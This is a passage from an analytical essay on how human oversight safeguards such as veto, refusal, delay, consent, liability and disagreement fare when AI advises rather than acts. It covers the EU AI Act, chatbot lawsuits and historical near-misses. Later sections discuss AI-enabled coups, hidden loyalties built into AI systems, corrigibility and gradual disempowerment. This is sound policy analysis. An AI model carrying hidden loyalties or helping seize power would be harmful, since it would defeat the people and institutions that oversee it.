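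The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores extended the rule to companies that only supply advice, if others rely heavily on that advice. By the same reasoning, the benefits software might be making the decision if caseworkers almost never depart from its recommendations.

This test is useful because it looks at what people do instead of what their job descriptions allow. But the court set no percentage, and any fixed one would be easy to meet by rejecting correct advice. A claims officer who rejects 4% of correct advice looks independent but leaves the company's customers worse off.

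The FDA's test for medical software is instead whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. In the benefits office, the test would be whether the software shows the caseworker the payslip and the rule it relied on, and whether she has time to read them. This roughly establishes whether she can check the advice, but not whether she does, and the puzzle experiments show how large that difference can be.

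Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs the design of high-risk systems, which include software that assesses eligibility for public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

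Awareness of the problem may do little to fix it. Shaw and Nave improved people's judgment by paying them for accuracy and telling them immediately when they were wrong. A benefits office can seldom give feedback that quickly, because an appeal may take months to show that a decision was wrong.

Under the original Act, Article 14 would begin to apply to most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

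### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting fully automated decisions, emphasising officials' discretion, and requiring meaningful human input. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises him as concluding that human oversight generally fails to fix what is wrong with controversial government algorithms, makes them look legitimate, and shields the agencies and vendors responsible for them from accountability.

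On this view, a government that would never let software cut off benefits by itself may adopt the same software once a caseworker has to confirm each decision. If she confirms nearly everything, families are no safer than if the software acted alone, but the government is now using it. Green would require the agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

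A defender of the rules can reply that a caseworker may know things the software doesn't. The mother who loses her payments can phone to explain that the payslip belongs to someone else with the same name. A caseworker who overrules the software for that reason is using information that wasn't in the file. The experiments mostly leave this out, because they give people and AI the same puzzle or case.

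This is a good reason to keep a person in the process, but it supports some arrangements much better than others. The caseworker can learn about the mix-up only if the family hears about the decision before it takes effect and can reach her. Chiodo and colleagues draw a similar distinction with a route planner. A driver who is offered one route can only accept or veto it. She contributes more if she chooses among several, and most if the software asks why she is travelling and when she needs to arrive, since it may then suggest the train. They argue that EU and UK law takes too little account of these differences.

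The reply also doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence, though doing so need not be difficult. An office could plant known errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did. If its caseworkers received 50 files with a wrong recommendation over a few months and caught half of them, the office would know the true rate at which they catch errors to within about 14 percentage points. It would need a similar number of files with correct recommendations to measure how often they reject good advice. It could also make some of the planted errors severe. A caseworker who misses small miscalculations but always notices when a family is about to lose its home may be worth keeping, even if she raises the total number of mistakes.

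## The safeguards that need a human to act last

A caseworker who confirms benefit decisions can catch errors and refuse an instruction she finds cruel. While a file waits for her review, the family has time to object. If a decision turns out badly, a court can ask her why she made it. Caseworkers in other offices may decide similar cases differently, so one mistake doesn't affect everyone. Software that stopped payments by itself would remove these safeguards unless its designers replaced them.

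### A veto and the time to use it

A veto works because nothing happens until a person acts, so the plan remains a plan if she is away, confused or unsure.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm without him, but he doubted it for a reason that nobody had programmed into the system.

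A persuasive adviser could defeat this kind of veto by explaining away the reason for it. It might have told Petrov that an attacker would begin with five missiles to destroy Soviet command posts. Even an honest adviser could do this if it relied on the same faulty satellites and offered the most likely explanation of their readings.

Where an AI acts, designers can partly replace the veto before an action with the ability to undo it afterward. An agent that tidies a company's database could mark records for deletion but keep them for 30 days, so that anyone who misses them can restore them. This doesn't work for a published message or a leaked password, which other people may already have copied. For such cases, designers can limit what the agent can do, or how much of it. A limit on each action is not enough, since an agent that may spend $100 at a time can still spend $50,000 in 500 payments.

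Delay helps even when nobody is planning to use a veto, because many mistakes become obvious if people wait. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital switched on faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders to US stock exchanges, and it lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes this as unsurprising, because no high-speed trading firm could stay profitable with many people involved in its decisions, and the people Knight did have could not work out the problem in time. If the software had only recommended trades, Knight would have lost far less, since its staff could not have typed in millions of orders in 45 minutes.

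But this protection is a by-product of human slowness, and that slowness costs money. Once a trader can accept a hundred recommendations with one click, most of the delay is gone, even though she still takes the last step.

Delay is also the easiest of these safeguards to build into an acting system, because software can wait as well as a person can. US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. A rule that halted Knight's program after a loss of $20 million would have stopped it in about two minutes. Someone still has to find out what is going wrong during the pause. A firm that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, which is a good reason to impose the rule on the whole market.

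### Refusing to carry out an order

Rulers need other people to arrest their opponents or fire on crowds, and those people may refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this restrains even dictators, who must avoid antagonising their security forces or doing too much harm to the part of the population those forces come from.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev planned to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's Alpha Group refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days. But a single refusal often fails to stop an order. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order.

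The number of people a ruler needs therefore matters. If a plot requires 100 people and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 13%. If it requires five people, the chance is 90%. Real refusals are not independent, since one person's refusal encourages others, but a smaller group is still easier to select and watch.

An AI that only advises leaves the soldiers in place, but it can replace many of the planners, analysts and lawyers around them. It could also help a ruler identify the officers least likely to object, or draft a legal opinion that makes an order look lawful. Such an opinion would be useful to the ruler because American soldiers have a duty to disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful, and many abuses of power are not.

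*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people's cooperation. A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that a government later adopts. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, even if the AI only answers questions.

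One replacement for a human who might refuse is an AI that refuses. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse as some of those others might have. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that developers train AI systems not to assist coups and that auditors check the systems for hidden loyalties.

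An AI's refusal could be firmer than a soldier's, because an AI has no family for a ruler to threaten. But if the Alpha Group had agreed to attack, another unit might still have refused, whereas a million copies of one model would mostly make the same choice. Whoever controls the model's training could also remove the refusal from every copy.

Corrigibility doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. A corrigible AI can decline to fire on a crowd, but it must then let the people in charge retrain it. The next version may fire, so the protection depends on who those people are. A law could require a court and the legislature to approve any change to the rules that military AI follows, so that a president who wanted a more obedient version would again need other people's cooperation.

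### The consent of the person affected

In 1908 Mary Schloendorff let doctors at a New York hospital examine a tumour while she was under ether. She said she had told them not to operate, but they removed it. In her case, the court wrote in 1914 that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits an assault, although it did not hold the hospital liable.

Schloendorff's consent as a patient was a separate safeguard from the surgeon's judgment. An AI that advised the surgeon would have preserved his veto without giving her one. This gap is easy to miss because people who ask for advice are often asking about themselves. But when a landlord asks an adviser whether to evict a tenant, the landlord, not the tenant, makes the final decision.

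The laws that protect the tenant entitle her to notice and a court hearing, and they would protect her equally well if software sent the notice. In general, a safeguard still works when an AI acts instead of advising if the safeguard depends on what happens to someone rather than on who does it.

An AI that acts on a person's body often cannot ask for her consent at the time. An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm, and by then the patient may be unconscious. She has to agree beforehand to a procedure whose purpose she understands, as the user of an insulin pump does. Her consent would not cover a new function that the manufacturer later added through a software update.

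Software can sometimes seek consent when people wouldn't have time to. Before a city digs up a street, a program could contact all 200 households, learn that one expects an ambulance every Tuesday, and reschedule the work. This would give residents more say than a human official usually does, provided their objections could change the plan.

### Responsibility for advice

People who may have to answer for a decision have a reason to make it carefully, and anyone the decision harms has someone to sue. With an advisory design, that person appears to be the user, since the user made the decision.

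Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* explains that the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in their well-known account of causation, separate causes from background conditions. A fire needs oxygen, fuel and a dropped match, but people call only the match its cause. In Hart and Honoré's account, someone else's later act breaks the chain of causation between the first person and the harm only if it is free, voluntary and informed.

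Bad advice can leave a person acting voluntarily but without the information she needs. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. If she followed the schedule without knowing the danger, her decision did not break the chain of causation by Hart and Honoré's test. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a similar claim by a Florida pastor, who alleges that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

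A user who knows exactly what he is doing presents the opposite difficulty. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. It says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

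Hart and Honoré's test favours OpenAI here, because a planned killing is normally a free and informed act. But US courts sometimes hold a defendant liable despite such an act by someone else. For example, a hotel that leaves its door locks broken can be liable when an intruder attacks a guest, because the locks are meant to prevent such attacks. A court could likewise ask whether a chatbot's safeguards should have caught a user who was planning violence.

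Causation is also central to the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to end his life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that the chatbot did not cause his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that, by his own account, he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT.

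Ayanian (2026), in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases to depend on causation. In California, however, a defendant's conduct only has to be a substantial factor in the harm. There can be more than one such factor, so a user's decision does not automatically clear the company whose chatbot advised him.

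Other claims depend less on who made the decision. If a chatbot is a defective product, its maker may be liable even if it was not careless. Ayanian notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, to which this rule does not apply. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app that a mother blames for her teenage son's suicide. The judge's reason, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, was that the claim arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Texas is suing OpenAI under consumer protection law over what it calls frequently harmful advice, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

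The Florida ruling only allowed the case to continue. An April 2026 ruling did the same for a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge in that suit was deciding whether to wait for related state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). It remains unclear how much responsibility a company keeps when a person carries out its chatbot's advice.

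Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television show, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had asked her to stay alert for hours in a car that mostly drove itself, and its engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

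An employer can use an advisory design to keep a person in the process mainly as someone to blame. If the AI acts instead, no person is there to take the blame for the company, which could make responsibility clearer. Victims would still need evidence, and a log is the best replacement for a human witness. In the Raine case, both sides rely on the same chat history. A log of an agent's actions could be even more useful, as long as the company cannot alter it and the people harmed can obtain it. The AI cannot pay damages, so lawmakers would have to decide which company pays, and they might require that company to carry insurance, as they do with drivers.

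### Many deciders with one adviser

Groups often decide better than their members do, because people make different mistakes. If each of nine councillors has an independent 70% chance of being right about a proposal, a majority of them will be right 90% of the time. If all nine instead follow an adviser that is right 85% of the time, each councillor's accuracy rises to 85% but the council's falls to 85%, because nobody is left to outvote the adviser when it is wrong.

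In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba reportedly thought war might have begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. By later accounts, three officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. If all three had consulted the same adviser about whether war had begun, their agreement would have been worth little more than a single opinion.

Advice given to many people can cause trouble even when it is correct for each of them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes drivers as becoming "appendages" of the software that gives them directions. For example, two side roads might each take 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on that road. If an app recommends the slightly clearer one to 1,000 drivers, their journey takes 30 minutes instead of the 20 it would have taken if they had split evenly. Each driver could have taken the other road, but none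 of them knew that the other 999 had the same instructions.

In this example, an acting system could do better than an adviser that treats each driver separately. Software that drove all 1,000 cars could send half of them down each road. An adviser could also give people different routes, but this is harder when the best plan for the group is slower for some drivers. In Braess's paradox, which Gwern also mentions, a new shortcut can make everybody's journey longer because each driver gains by taking it. An adviser would have to persuade drivers to ignore a faster route, and any of them could refuse.

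Many voters can also come to rely on the same adviser. Suppose that in an electorate of a million people, 200,000 ask the same chatbot about the candidates. If a misleading answer led 2% of them (4,000 people) to switch from candidate A to candidate B, the gap would move by 8,000 votes. If they instead asked different friends and 4,000 switched in random directions, most of the switches would cancel out, and the gap would typically move by only about 130 votes.

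Real voters use several chatbots and other sources, so one error would probably have a smaller effect. But requiring a person to take the last step gives no protection here, because each voter already casts her own ballot.

Using several AI systems can restore some disagreement if separate developers build them and tests show that they make different mistakes. It would also help to ask the councillors to write down their own views before they see the advice. For a system that acts directly on people, the developer can release each change to 1% of users first, which limits how many people an error can affect before someone notices it.

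### When the last word belongs to the wrong person

The case for letting a person act last depends on that person being more likely to prevent harm than to cause it. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into a mountainside. All 150 people on board died. A program that could only advise the co-pilot would not have saved them, but one that could take control might have. Some American F-16 fighter jets have software that takes control and pulls up when it predicts a crash into the ground.

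People can also misuse a perfectly honest adviser, and the safety guarantees for Scientist AI do not prevent this. Yoshua Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than losing control of AI, partly because he now sees a technical way to prevent unintended loss of control.

An adviser can refuse to answer, as LawZero's guardrail does when it predicts harm, but it has to decide when the question arrives, and the danger may not be visible yet. A thief might ask for help writing a polite letter from a bank, then ask how a payment system works, and carry out the fraud himself weeks later, when nobody can withdraw the answers. If he instead asked an agent to move a pensioner's savings, it would see the destination account and her previous payments, and could stop before the money left.

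A thief who has only an adviser must do the work himself, which limits how many people he can rob. If he could rob ten people a month with an adviser's help and attempt 1,000 thefts a month with an agent, the agent would have to block 99% of the attempts to keep the number of victims the same. An agent is therefore a better safeguard against malicious users only if it recognises and refuses harmful tasks very reliably.

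For the most dangerous actions, designers can require approval from both the person and the AI. If each would independently let through 10% of harmful actions, only 1% would get past both. But good actions would also need both approvals, and if each would independently block 5% of those by mistake, together they would block nearly 10%. Bengio's plan to use an honest predictor as a guardrail on other systems' actions would work this way wherever a person also has to approve.

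An AI that can block people will sometimes block them wrongly. A pilot may need to land a failing aircraft in a field, which collision-avoidance software could mistake for a crash. Someone must be able to overrule the AI, but the person it blocked need not be able to do so alone. After the Germanwings crash, many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times.

### When institutions stop needing people

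A government could keep a person in each of these positions while that person's influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff their offices. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI takes over this work, people's deliberate influence will weaken too.

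A strike's power depends on how much the employer needs the workers. When a port needs 1,000 dockers to move its cargo, they can close it by refusing to work. If automated cranes come to handle 95% of the cargo, a strike stops only the other 5%. The dockers still have the legal right to strike, but nobody has to negotiate with them when they do.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a future to states that live on oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens, who take less part in politics as a result. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might likewise have little reason to listen to voters. An advisory design would not prevent this. In one of their scenarios, politicians still appear to make the decisions but increasingly rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. This trend is hard to resist because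 companies and countries that insist on human decisions may lose out to competitors that do not.

The comparison with oil is inconclusive. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. It still taxes its citizens, so it is an imperfect test, but it suggests that people may be able to secure rights while institutions still need them and keep those rights afterwards.

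*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while armies and tax offices still needed people, much of the protection would remain. But the disempowerment argument requires only that AI become a cheaper substitute for people in enough jobs that their refusals lose their force, even if it doesn't surpass them at everything.

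Laws that require human officials to make certain decisions could preserve some of a government's dependence on people. If a government cannot stop a benefit without a caseworker's decision, it has to employ thousands of caseworkers who might refuse. This protects families only if the caseworkers are hard to replace and the government cannot easily repeal the law.

| Safeguard | What it requires | What defeats it when the AI advises | What might replace it when the AI acts |
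|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | A person with grounds for doubt who can afford to say no | Advice that explains the doubt away | Actions people can undo, and limits on their total scope |
| Refusal on grounds of conscience | Many people whose cooperation a ruler needs | AI that does the work of planners, analysts and lawyers | An AI that refuses, and that no ruler can retrain alone |
| Delay | Time, and someone who uses it to look for problems | Accepting recommendations in bulk | Automatic pauses that apply to all competitors |
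| Consent | A real choice for the person affected | A design that consults only the user | Advance consent for a stated purpose, or notice and a hearing |
| Responsibility | Someone who had control and can pay for the harm | Blame that falls on an operator with little control | Secure logs, and liability for the companies involved |
| Disagreement | Deciders who make different mistakes | One adviser that serves them all | Separately built systems, and gradual release of changes |
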